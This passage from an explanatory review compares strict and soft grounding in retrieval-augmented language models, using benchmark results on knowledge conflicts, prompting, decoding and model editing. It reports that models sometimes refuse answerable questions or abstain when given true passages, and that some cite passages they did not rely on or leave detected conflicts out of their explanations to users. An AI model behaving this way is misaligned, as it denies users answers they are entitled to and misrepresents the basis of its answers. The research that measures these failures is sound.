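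The rates of unnecessary refusal come from questions that count as answerable but each contain a mild flaw. All the leading models had answered the original single-passage questions correctly, so GPT-4o's 62.8% measures how strongly it reacts to small defects in a question or text, not how often it would decline an ordinary question with a clear passage.

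## What happens when the retrieved text and the model's memory disagree?

Retrieved text can give a definite but false answer. A strictly grounded model is likely to repeat the error, because the text answers the question and so gives it no reason to decline. Whether soft grounding does better depends on what the model remembers and whether it follows its memory or the text.

| Text | Memory | Strict grounding | Soft grounding |
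|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right if the model follows the text |
| False | Right | Wrong | Right if the model keeps to its memory |
| False | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The table shows what happens if the model attempts an answer and obeys its instructions. In practice, a strict model sometimes declines to answer when the text is false, as Fasolino's often did with altered passages. When the text and the model's memory are both wrong, declining is the best possible outcome under either policy.

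Strict grounding works better when the retrieved text is right and the model's memory is wrong, which often happens with facts that changed or emerged after training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked GPT-4o about news stories from March 2024. It answered 8.8% of the questions correctly from memory and 97.1% with the right article in the prompt. Strict grounding also helps with private documents. For example, it stops the model from describing a typical refund policy instead of the company's own.

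Soft grounding can outperform strict grounding when the retrieved text is false and the model's memory is right, but only if the model detects the error or at least gives its memory more weight than the text. If it follows the text, it gives the same wrong answer as a strictly grounded model.

### Early experiments

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) created conflicts by replacing every mention of the answer in a passage with another name, date, number or place of the same type. Models often still gave the answer they had learned in training.

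Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that such swaps were too clumsy to be believable. In one example, the altered passage called London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." For a fairer test, they recorded each model's answer from memory and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The model then had to choose between the two answers or reply "Uncertain". The table shows how often three models kept their original answer on one set of questions, excluding "Uncertain" replies.

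| Passages that agreed with the memory | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

The models nearly always followed the passages when every passage contradicted their memory. But GPT-4 kept its answer half the time when one passage agreed with its memory and two disagreed. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

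The first row overstates how readily the models accepted false passages. The test included questions that the models had answered wrongly from memory, so some of the contradicting passages were true. The prompt also told the models to answer from the evidence, which partly explains why they followed it.

Wu and colleagues measured the two directions of conflict separately. They altered the answers in documents on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, with changes ranging from slight to absurd. Their standard prompt told models to use the retrieved context but didn't forbid them from answering from memory. Where the percentages for a kind of conflict add up to less than 100%, the model gave some other answer in the remaining cases.

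| Model | False text, right memory: followed text | False text, right memory: kept memory | Right text, wrong memory: followed text | Right text, wrong memory: kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
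| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

The paper's abstract reports that models override correct memory over 60% of the time, but only the two GPT models did so that often. When the retrieved text was right and the model's memory was wrong, no model answered from memory more than 7.4% of the time. Banning memory, as strict grounding does, could therefore have improved few answers in these cases.

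Models followed the text less often when its claim was further from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted 30 mg when the document gave that figure, but it also accepted 45 mg, which is 50% too high. When the document gave 300 mg, ten times the reference answer, the model went back to 20 mg.

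Models also followed the document less often when they gave their answer from memory a higher probability. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the rate by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the topic. But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found almost no such effect in four of five models when a single document contradicted their answers. Those four followed the document in at least 94% of cases, even when their confidence in their own answer was highest.

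Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 followed the document less often when the prompt asked for "reasonable judgment" than when it demanded strict adherence. The rate also fell faster under the "reasonable judgment" prompt as the model's confidence rose. GPT-4o similarly followed an altered document less often when four similar documents were added, adopting the false answer in 38.3% of cases instead of 58.2%, while its use of correct documents fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%.

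These rates can be used to estimate roughly how often documents must be false before access to memory improves accuracy. Suppose a strict model always follows the text, and errors in the text are unrelated to errors in memory. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of all the questions correctly without documents. At the rates in the table, once about one document in eight was false, it would gain more right answers by rejecting false text than it would lose by keeping wrong memories when the text was correct. If its other wrong answers to correct documents also count as losses, the threshold is about one in four. Both figures are probably too low for ordinary errors, because some of the altered documents were so absurd that they were easy to reject.

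### The same false passage with different instructions

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested how much the instruction alone changes a model's response to false text. They took 3,629 questions about dated news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages for each: one supporting the right answer, one supporting an invented answer and one containing neither answer. They kept the passages fixed while changing the prompts.

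The baseline prompt is soft. It warns that the context may be incorrect and tells the model to give the answer it believes when the context conflicts with its memory. A second prompt, Verify, tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, but also to use it as "the primary basis" for its decision. The table covers 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs.

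| Model | Adopted false answer: soft | Adopted false answer: Verify | Right with true passage: soft | Right with true passage: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

Verify made every model worse with both kinds of passage. With true passages, the models lost correct answers mostly by abstaining (536 of the 550 that GPT-5.1 lost). A model could fail with both the true and the false passage on the same question. For example, one question asked which caucus two members of Congress, Greene and Gosar, tried to form in April 2021. Under Verify, o4-mini declined to answer when the passage gave the right name, America First Caucus, but accepted "Freedom First Caucus" when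 the passage gave that instead.

The Verify prompt combines a check with a rule about which source takes priority. To separate their effects, Lai and Huang added one prompt that makes the passage the primary source without asking for a check, and another that asks the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge. They used 902 questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

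| Model | Soft baseline | Weigh both | Passage first, no check | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 69.0% | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.1% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% |

Putting the passage first raised adoption of false answers in all five models, and Verify lowered it again in all five. This suggests that the priority rule is more likely than the request to check to have caused the increase, but the prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate either instruction. The passage-first prompt is a compromise between strict and soft grounding because it lets the model use its memory when the passage is insufficient. This solves the problem of missing text, but the model can still adopt false answers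 from the passage.

Lai and Huang also ran a fully strict prompt on all 1,802 questions about events after the cutoffs, of which the models could answer at most 10% from memory. The strict and soft adoption rates differed by no more than 2.2 points for four of the six models. The soft rate was lower for the other two, o4-mini (80.5% against 94.8%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (71.6% against 88.5%). But with the soft prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave the right answer from only 71.6% of the true passages, so it was more cautious than the other models but no better at telling true passages from false ones.

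One weakness of the study is that Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers, and no human checked its judgments. A second model agreed with 92% of the judgments in a sample of 200 and 99.4% in a larger set, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the large differences.

### Asking a model to compare the text with its memory

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that ask a model to look for conflicts. They altered the supporting text for 2,250 items from HotpotQA and two other datasets. The standard prompt asked for a concise answer based on the context. A conflict-aware prompt let the model use its own knowledge and told it not to follow the text blindly when it contradicted well-established facts. A five-step prompt told the model to state the answer the text implied, state its own answer, compare the two, identify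 the claims behind any conflict, and then decide. The table gives accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Prompt | Swapped names | Contradictions | Shifted dates | Distracting evidence | Average, altered text | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% | – |
| Standard | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 84.9% |
| Conflict-aware | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% | Not reported |
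| Five-step | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

Telling the model only to watch for conflicts produced about two-thirds of the gain from the five-step prompt. Both prompts helped a great deal with swapped names and contradictions, but made no clear difference with shifted dates or distracting evidence. A model may know who did something without remembering the year well enough to reject a wrong one.

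The five-step prompt lowered accuracy on the original text by 17.7 points and raised it on the altered text by 15.1. At those rates, it would beat the standard prompt only if more than about 54% of the retrieved texts were false, and few developers would keep a collection with that many false texts. Chen and colleagues present the prompt as a diagnostic tool, not a product. The conflict-aware prompt may have a better tradeoff, but we can't tell without its accuracy on the original text.

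The altered passages were also less harmful than false text can be. With the standard prompt, the model scored 18 points higher with them than with no documents, so many must still have contained useful evidence. With the five-step prompt, it scored higher on the altered text than on the original, which is odd because the original should be easier. Chen and colleagues suggest that the alterations left other evidence intact and that the scoring may have credited hedged answers. The remaining evidence could explain a high score on the altered text, but not why the model scored lower on the original.

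A harsher test used 500 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and gave the model the misconception as context. Accuracy was 15.0% with the standard prompt and 62.0% with the five steps. The researchers didn't run these questions without documents, so the figures don't show how many answers the misconceptions changed from right to wrong.

It is also unclear whether the written comparison determines the answer. Chen and colleagues inserted a statement into the models' reasoning that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, but that of three Claude models hardly changed. The five steps had raised the Claude models' accuracy by only 2.2 to 4.6 points, and something other than the written comparison may have produced that gain.

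### Misleading documents from the web

Misleading documents on the web often don't contradict the truth as directly as altered passages do. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGuard, a dataset of 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates and Reddit posts on the same subjects. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated the claims, and models had to label each one true or false. All eight models tested were less accurate with retrieved posts than with none. The table shows the results for four of them.

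| Model | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Only misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

The prompt with documents used soft grounding. It included a warning that the context was "NOT ALWAYS relevant or correct" and an instruction to the model to use its own judgment. It also required a verdict, so refusals can't explain the losses. RAGuard is evidence that soft grounding, too, can perform worse than no retrieval. The study had no strict condition, so it doesn't show whether strict grounding would have done better or worse.

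The last column exaggerates how dangerous typical posts are. It uses posts that Zeng and colleagues labeled misleading because GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict when it judged the claim from them, so a low score was almost guaranteed. Only 788 of the claims had such a post, so the last column presumably covers only those claims, while the first covers all of them. The 21-point drop for GPT-4o may therefore partly reflect harder claims. The second and third columns are a better guide to ordinary retrieval. The top result was misleading for 21.3% of claims, and at least one of the top five was misleading for 44.8%.

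The errors show why a model's memory may not help. One post mentioned an unrelated cost of 300 million dollars, and a model used it to support a claim about 300 billion. Another gave accurate job figures for 2024, which led a model to reject a claim about the 2000s. Even a model with the correct 2024 figures in its memory could be misled, because the mistake was applying them to the wrong period. Four people who judged 64 of the claims were not misled overall, but the group is too small to show how much better people are at avoiding these errors.

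### What permission to use memory can protect against

The documents misled models less often when the model knew the answer. Lai and Huang asked each model every question without a passage and called a question "known" if the model answered correctly. They also tested a memory-first prompt, in which they warned the model that the context might be deliberately misleading and told it that its own knowledge takes precedence. The next table shows how often models adopted the false answer on events before their cutoffs.

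| Model | Known: soft | Known: memory first | Unknown: soft | Unknown: memory first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 12.9% | 76.4% | 54.1% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 13.8% | 53.8% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 29.8% | 91.6% | 68.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 47.8% | 92.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 53.5% | 94.0% | 84.5% |

Even with the soft prompt, GPT-4.1 mini adopted the false answer to 74.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage. A prompt that gave memory explicit priority lowered this rate for every model and changed accuracy with true passages by less than a point. For events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, Lai and Huang tested the memory-first prompt only on o4-mini. Its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points, and it still adopted 75.2% of the false answers.

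Lai and Huang also report that the memory-first prompt restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the right answers that Verify had displaced. Those figures cover only questions the models had answered correctly with the soft prompt, so they mainly show that the two prompts agree. The table is better evidence that memory-first wording improves on a plain soft prompt.

Canedo paired each question with the facts collected for a different question, which were true but irrelevant, and found an even sharper divide between known and unknown answers.

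| Prompt | Correct set of facts (token F1) | Another question's facts (token F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.579 | 0.005 |
| Permissive | 0.627 | 0.231 |

With the wrong facts and the permissive prompt, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without documents and 0.006 on those they couldn't, so almost all of the overall score of 0.231 came from memory. With the strict prompt, they scored 0.005, mostly because they declined to answer, which was the right response to facts that didn't answer the question. Canedo's parser problem also makes the gap between the two prompts imprecise.

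Canedo cautions that this was not a test of deliberately planted falsehoods. The substitution both removed useful facts and added irrelevant ones, and nobody chose the replacements to support a wrong answer. Results also varied by model. GPT-5 scored 0.387 with the wrong facts and 0.334 with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with the wrong facts. The prompts with and without facts differed, so these comparisons are approximate.

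A model that has the right answer in memory may still fail to detect a conflict with the retrieved text. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that the most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model follows the conflicting document without registering the disagreement. Models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer. Gemini and two open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that methods that let the model choose the source follow false context almost as often as methods that always favor the context.

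Letting a model use its memory can protect users when the retrieved text openly contradicts something the model learned correctly, especially if the prompt gives memory priority. It helps little on recent, private or obscure subjects, where the model has no correct answer to fall back on, or when the retrieved text is accurate but about the wrong year or person. In those cases, a softly grounded model depends on the quality of its documents almost as much as a strictly grounded one does.

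## Do models keep to the text when told to, and what makes them stricter?

A strict prompt doesn't remove what a model already knows, so the model may follow the prompt on one question and answer from memory on the next. Developers can make the model stricter by rewording the prompt, changing how the model chooses each word, or altering the model itself. These methods also tend to make the model repeat more of the errors in the retrieved text.

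### Testing with invented facts

If the text and the model's memory contain the same answer, a correct reply doesn't show which one the model used. Researchers therefore test models by altering facts in the text, inventing facts the model can't have learned, or removing the answer from the text to see whether the model declines to answer.

*PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests models with invented values. A language model writes a document about a fact, such as the date of a concert, with a placeholder where the date should be. A program fills the placeholder with different dates, and the model under test answers the same question once for each version. A model that ignores the document will tend to give the same date every time, in which case it can be right at most once. In the main test, each question has three versions, and the prompt also includes up to nine distracting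 documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models on the 3,887 English questions.

| Model | Overall | Finding a fact | Combining facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 94.9 | 85.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0 | 93.2 | 82.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 79.1 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 81.6 | 65.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off | 65.4 | 84.8 | 61.1 | 58.5 |
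| Gemma 3 4B | 57.6 | 78.0 | 48.5 | 59.4 |

Even the smallest model usually found a single invented fact. The errors don't show how often models fell back on memory, because a model can also misread the documents. For example, when asked when Mozart performed the Turkish March, GPT-4o gave a date from a distracting document about a different performer. For about 30% of questions, the Qwen2.5 models answered correctly with some values and wrongly with others, although only the values in the document had changed. Memory may explain some of those cases, but the paper doesn't separate it from other causes.

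PRGB's reasoning questions require some outside knowledge. One asks what it costs to borrow books from Harvard, and the document gives the fees for Ivy League schools. The model has to know that Harvard is one of them, so a model that used only the document would decline. Tan and colleagues also left out the usual instruction to decline if the answer is missing, because models that follow instructions well decline more often, which would distort the scores. PRGB therefore measures how well models use a text, not whether they obey an instruction to ignore their own knowledge.

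### Testing with the answer missing

In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 983 cases built from real queries to company systems in China, in fields such as medicine, law and finance. In 227 of the cases, the documents were on topic but lacked the information needed to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly declined to answer 42.7% of these, the highest rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 33.6%, GPT-4.1 10.1% and Qwen3-30B-Instruct 6.6%.

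Some prompts included explicit rules for handling evidence. Rules of this kind significantly raised the rate of correct refusals in only two of the 13 models, but they helped all 13 notice contradictions between documents. Miao and colleagues suggest that a contradiction is visible in the text, while noticing that information is missing requires the model to separate what it read from what it already knew. The comparison is weak because the researchers didn't assign the rules at random. The category also includes rules about citations and sources, so some of these prompts may not have told the model to decline to answer.

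The prompts were also long. Each had about eight requirements, on matters such as role, format and length, so an instruction to decline was easy to miss. On the cases with distracting documents, the best model met 83.8% of its requirements but met all of them in only 26.8% of its replies. The drop between the two figures, which Miao and colleagues call a collapse, is about what arithmetic predicts. A model that meets each of eight independent requirements 83.8% of the time will meet all eight about 24% of the time.

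### Why some tests find complete obedience and others find leaks

Fasolino's model declined every question when it received off-topic passages, and Canedo's six models, which included GPT-5, scored close to zero with a strict prompt and no facts. Those prompts were short, and the answer was obviously missing. The EnterpriseRAG prompts were long and the documents looked relevant, which probably explains much of the difference.

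Strictness also varies by model. Wang and colleagues told six models to use only applicable text, not to correct it with outside knowledge, and to abstain if no text applied. The table covers questions that each model had answered correctly without documents, so it could always have answered from memory. In the first two columns, the text gave a false answer, which the instruction required the model to repeat. In the last column, the text was true but about another year, place or entity, so the model should have abstained.

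| Model | Repeated false text: no instruction | Repeated false text: with instruction | Declined text about something else: with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.7% | 43.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.9% | 48.9% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.4% | 87.7% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.8% | 65.6% | 93.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.9% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 76.7% | 77.5% | 28.7% |

Most models followed the instruction to use only the text when the text was about something else. The average share of correct answers, which could not have come from that text, fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. OLMo-2-13B failed mainly by misapplying the text rather than by using its memory, giving the answer for the wrong year, place or entity 62.6% of the time.

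When the text was false, the instruction to follow it made three models do so less often. On average, the models still gave the correct answer 13.9% of the time with the instruction, compared with 17.9% without it. Abstentions rose from 6.4% to 13.2%, so some models may have taken the instruction as a general call for caution.

Further training can also change how a model responds to the same prompt. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. All four received the same passages and a prompt to answer only from them or reply "I don't know", yet their refusal rates ranged from 15% to 52%.

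There is only thin evidence that models' own knowledge leaks into their answers more often on familiar subjects. *MemoReason* (2026) compares nine models on factual documents and fictitious counterparts. Models seemed slightly more likely to answer without enough evidence when the document was factual, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On one set of questions whose answers the models had to extract from the text, all nine scored lower with the fictitious version, and the drop was statistically significant for six. Memory may therefore help models on ordinary reading tests, although this result doesn't show that they copied answers from memory.

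### Answers recalled from memory and then cited

A model can recall an answer from memory and then cite a passage that matches it, so a citation doesn't prove that the answer came from the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this practice post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They distinguish between a correct citation, in which the passage supports the statement, and a faithful one, in which the model also relied on the passage. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

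Khan and Bhuyan refined the test for this:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer and add them to the end of a passage the model didn't cite for it.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the original article was still in the prompt.

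With the added words in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved its citation to the other passage in about 13% of cases (145 of 1,123) across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. The added words must have caused the change, because without them the prompt is identical to the original and the model never cites the other passage for that sentence. The three search agents, which were trained with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall.

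The test shows that models sometimes choose citations by matching words, but not that the answers came from memory, because a model could read the answer in one passage and then cite another. A correct citation lets a user check the answer even if the model added it afterwards, but it isn't evidence that the model obeyed a strict prompt.

Canedo looks for recall by checking whether the facts a model lists as evidence appear in its prompt. If an answer is correct but its evidence is invented, that suggests the model recalled the answer. Genuine evidence is consistent with reading, but this check can miss recall too, since a model can recall an answer and then find a fact in the prompt that supports it.

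### Tracing the source inside a model

Some researchers look inside the model instead of at its answers. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama-2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2 on 1,209 factual prompts, with and without a supporting text written by GPT-4. In a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the subject is the Eiffel Tower. Earlier research had found that models working without documents retrieve the stored fact largely at the subject's last token.

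In causal tracing, their main method, the researchers first run the model normally and record its internal values. They then run it again with part of the prompt scrambled, which makes the right answer less likely. Finally, they restore one recorded value at a time and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. A large recovery means the restored value matters to the answer.

Adding the text reduced the average effect at the subject's last token about tenfold in Llama-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2. Ghosh and colleagues also blocked the model from passing information directly from the subject to the last position in the prompt, where it produces the answer. This lowered the probability of the answer by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2 without documents, but by less than 5% with them. They conclude that the models take a shortcut, drawing the answer from the text and using their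 memory very little.

In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) similarly found that ATLAS, a model designed for use with retrieval, relied more on the retrieved text than on its own knowledge when it could use either. They also found that it has separate mechanisms for judging whether the text is relevant and for copying from it.

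Both studies suggest that models often favor a text that contains the answer, even without a strict instruction. But Ghosh and colleagues tested small models with short, helpful texts. A supporting text may name the subject again, and the model could retrieve the fact from that second mention, which would make memory look less important than it was. They also didn't test texts that lack the answer, where a strict prompt is most likely to fail.

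### Rewording the prompt

Early work on stricter prompts changed how the question referred to the text. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023), Wenxuan Zhou and colleagues presented the text as someone's opinion. In the version reproduced in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), the prompt puts "Bob said" before the text, then asks the question "in Bob's opinion". The question is then about what Bob said rather than about the world, so a false text no longer conflicts with the right answer. Zhou and colleagues also tested attributed prompts, which ask for the answer according to the text.

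Rewording the prompt takes little effort and can be done with any model, but the gains vary. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct deliberately false texts and a prompt that combined the opinion format with an instruction. The rate at which the model gave the text's answer rose from 26.2% to 66.2% on simple questions, but only from 14.9% to 16.8% on questions that require several steps.

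### Changing how the model chooses words

A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced context-aware decoding in *Trusting Your Evidence*. The model computes the probabilities twice, with and without the documents, and favors tokens that the documents made more likely. For a question x, documents d and a possible next token y, the score is

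score(y) = (1 + w) × log P(y | x, d) − w × log P(y | x)

Both probabilities also depend on the words the model has written so far. The weight w sets the strictness, and at w = 0 the model behaves normally. Suppose the text falsely says London is in France. Without the text, the model gives "England" a probability of 0.80 and "France" 0.05. With the text, it gives them 0.50 and 0.40, so it would normally still answer "England". At w = 1, the score for each answer is equivalent to squaring its probability with the text and dividing by its probability without the text. That gives 0.50²/0.80 = 0.31 for "England" and 0.40²/0.05 = 3.2 for "France", so the model answers "France".

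Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, developed a method called CK-PLUG that can move a model toward either source. It intervenes only at tokens where the text and the memory seem to conflict, which it detects from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. The method subtracts the entropy with the text from the entropy without it, and calls the result the confidence gain. A negative value means that the text made the model less certain. For example, if the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without the text, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the text changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit and the confidence gain is −0.53. CK-PLUG then replaces the usual probabilities with ones based on this score:

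score(y) = α × log P(y | x) + (1 − α) × log [P(y | x, d) / P(y | x)]

The first term represents memory and the second represents what the text added. At α = 1 only memory counts, and at α = 0 only the text's contribution does. At α = 0.5 the two terms add up to half of log P(y | x, d), so the tokens rank in the same order as in the unmodified model. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on questions whose retrieved text contained a false answer.

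| Setting | Gave text's answer | Gave memory's answer | Reported share from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.9% | 34.1% | 43.5% |
| α = 0 | 63.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 42.1% |
| α = 1 | 22.5% | 57.6% | 71.9% |

The last column counts only answers that matched one of the two sources. The paper's abstract reports 42.1% for the unmodified model, but the results table lists 43.5% for that model and 42.1% for α = 0.5. Either way, the setting has a large effect. At α = 0, the model repeated the false answer 19.6 percentage points more often than the unmodified model did and gave its own answer 26.8 points less often.

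The entropy test can miss a conflict if a false text makes the model very confident in the false answer. In the example above, a text that raised the false answer from 0.1 to 0.95 would lower the entropy to 0.29 bits, so CK-PLUG would not intervene. This may be one reason the model still gave the text's answer 22.5% of the time at α = 1. But skipping the test and applying the formula to every token works worse. At α = 0, the share of Llama-3-8B's replies that contained either expected answer fell from 82.4% with the test to 53.8% without it.

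Bi and colleagues report that the model's output stays fluent, but one of their examples raises doubts. They asked Llama-3-8B for the capital of the Habsburg Empire and gave it a text altered to name Montreal. The model answered "Vienna" at α = 1 and named Montreal at α = 0, but the second reply contained several misspellings, including "Haburg".

CK-PLUG can also set α automatically, giving memory more weight when the text makes the model less certain. With ordinary retrieved passages, this raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 43.1% to 46.7% and lowered it on the fact-checking dataset FEVER from 86.4% to 86.1%. Both decoding methods need extra computation and access to the model's token probabilities, so developers can't apply them to a model that returns only text.

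### Changing the model itself

Huang and colleagues' method, ParamMute, weakens the parts of a model that seem to supply stored facts. Earlier research located much of a language model's stored knowledge in its feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers that move information between tokens. Huang and colleagues compared neuron activity in each feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that more neurons were active in layers 20 to 29 when the model's answers contradicted the text than when they agreed with it.

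ParamMute selects the eight layers with the largest difference and multiplies their activations by a number between 0 and 1. The main experiments use 0, which switches the layers off. The researchers then train the model to give the right answer from the text and to make that answer at least a set margin more likely with the text than without it.

The layers may not be specific to ignoring a text. The dataset takes its labels from answers the model gave without documents, so high activity may partly reflect wrong recall. Switching off randomly chosen feed-forward layers worked nearly as well, with the trained model giving the text's answer 67.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the selected layers.

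Either step alone produced most of the improvement. When a true text contradicted the model's memory, the unmodified model gave the text's answer 63.4% of the time. Switching off layers without training raised this to 68.6%, and training alone raised it to 69.5%, the same as both together. Combining the two mainly reduced answers from memory, from 7.0% with training alone to 6.2%.

The full method leaves the model almost unable to answer without documents. Huang and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the right answer. The method raised perplexity without documents from 28 to a value the paper lists as infinite. A developer who also wanted to offer soft grounding would need to keep the original model.

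### What strictness gains with true text and loses with false text

Huang and colleagues used the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct model to compare prompting, decoding and training. In the table below, the first two result columns are averages over six datasets in which the text was right and the model's memory was wrong. The last two cover simple questions from ConFiQA, a dataset with deliberately false texts, where the model's memory is usually right. COIECD is a decoding method that, like CK-PLUG, uses both entropy and a comparison of the probabilities with and without the text.

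| Method | True text: text's answer | True text: memory's answer | False text: text's answer | False text: memory's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 10.9% | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| Attributed prompt | 62.2% | 10.0% | 47.3% | 25.8% |
| Opinion and instruction prompt | 55.6% | 7.9% | 66.2% | 13.7% |
| COIECD | 62.8% | 10.3% | 71.7% | 15.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8% | 6.8% | 78.0% | 5.0% |
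| ParamMute | 69.5% | 6.2% | 81.2% | 3.7% |

Every method made the model much more likely to repeat a false answer from the text. Only the two methods that involved training also produced more right answers when the text was true. The prompts and COIECD reduced answers from memory, but the model didn't replace them with the answer in the text often enough to improve accuracy. With the opinion prompt, accuracy on true text fell by nearly eight points.

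For a user who wants the truth, the answers in the third column are errors, although researchers often present them as a gain in faithfulness. ParamMute raised correct answers by 6.2 points when the text was right and the model's memory was wrong, but it cut answers from memory by 34.8 points when the text was false. At those rates, it would improve accuracy only if the first situation were more than about 5.6 times as common as the second. This ratio is only a rough guide because the datasets differ and the false texts are artificial.

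The size of these effects also depends on the test. Without any added method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the answer in the false text 26.2% of the time on ConFiQA in Huang and colleagues' experiment and 54.2% in Bi and colleagues'. A developer choosing a method should therefore measure the unmodified model with the same prompt and documents, including some documents that contain errors.

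## What determines which policy wins?

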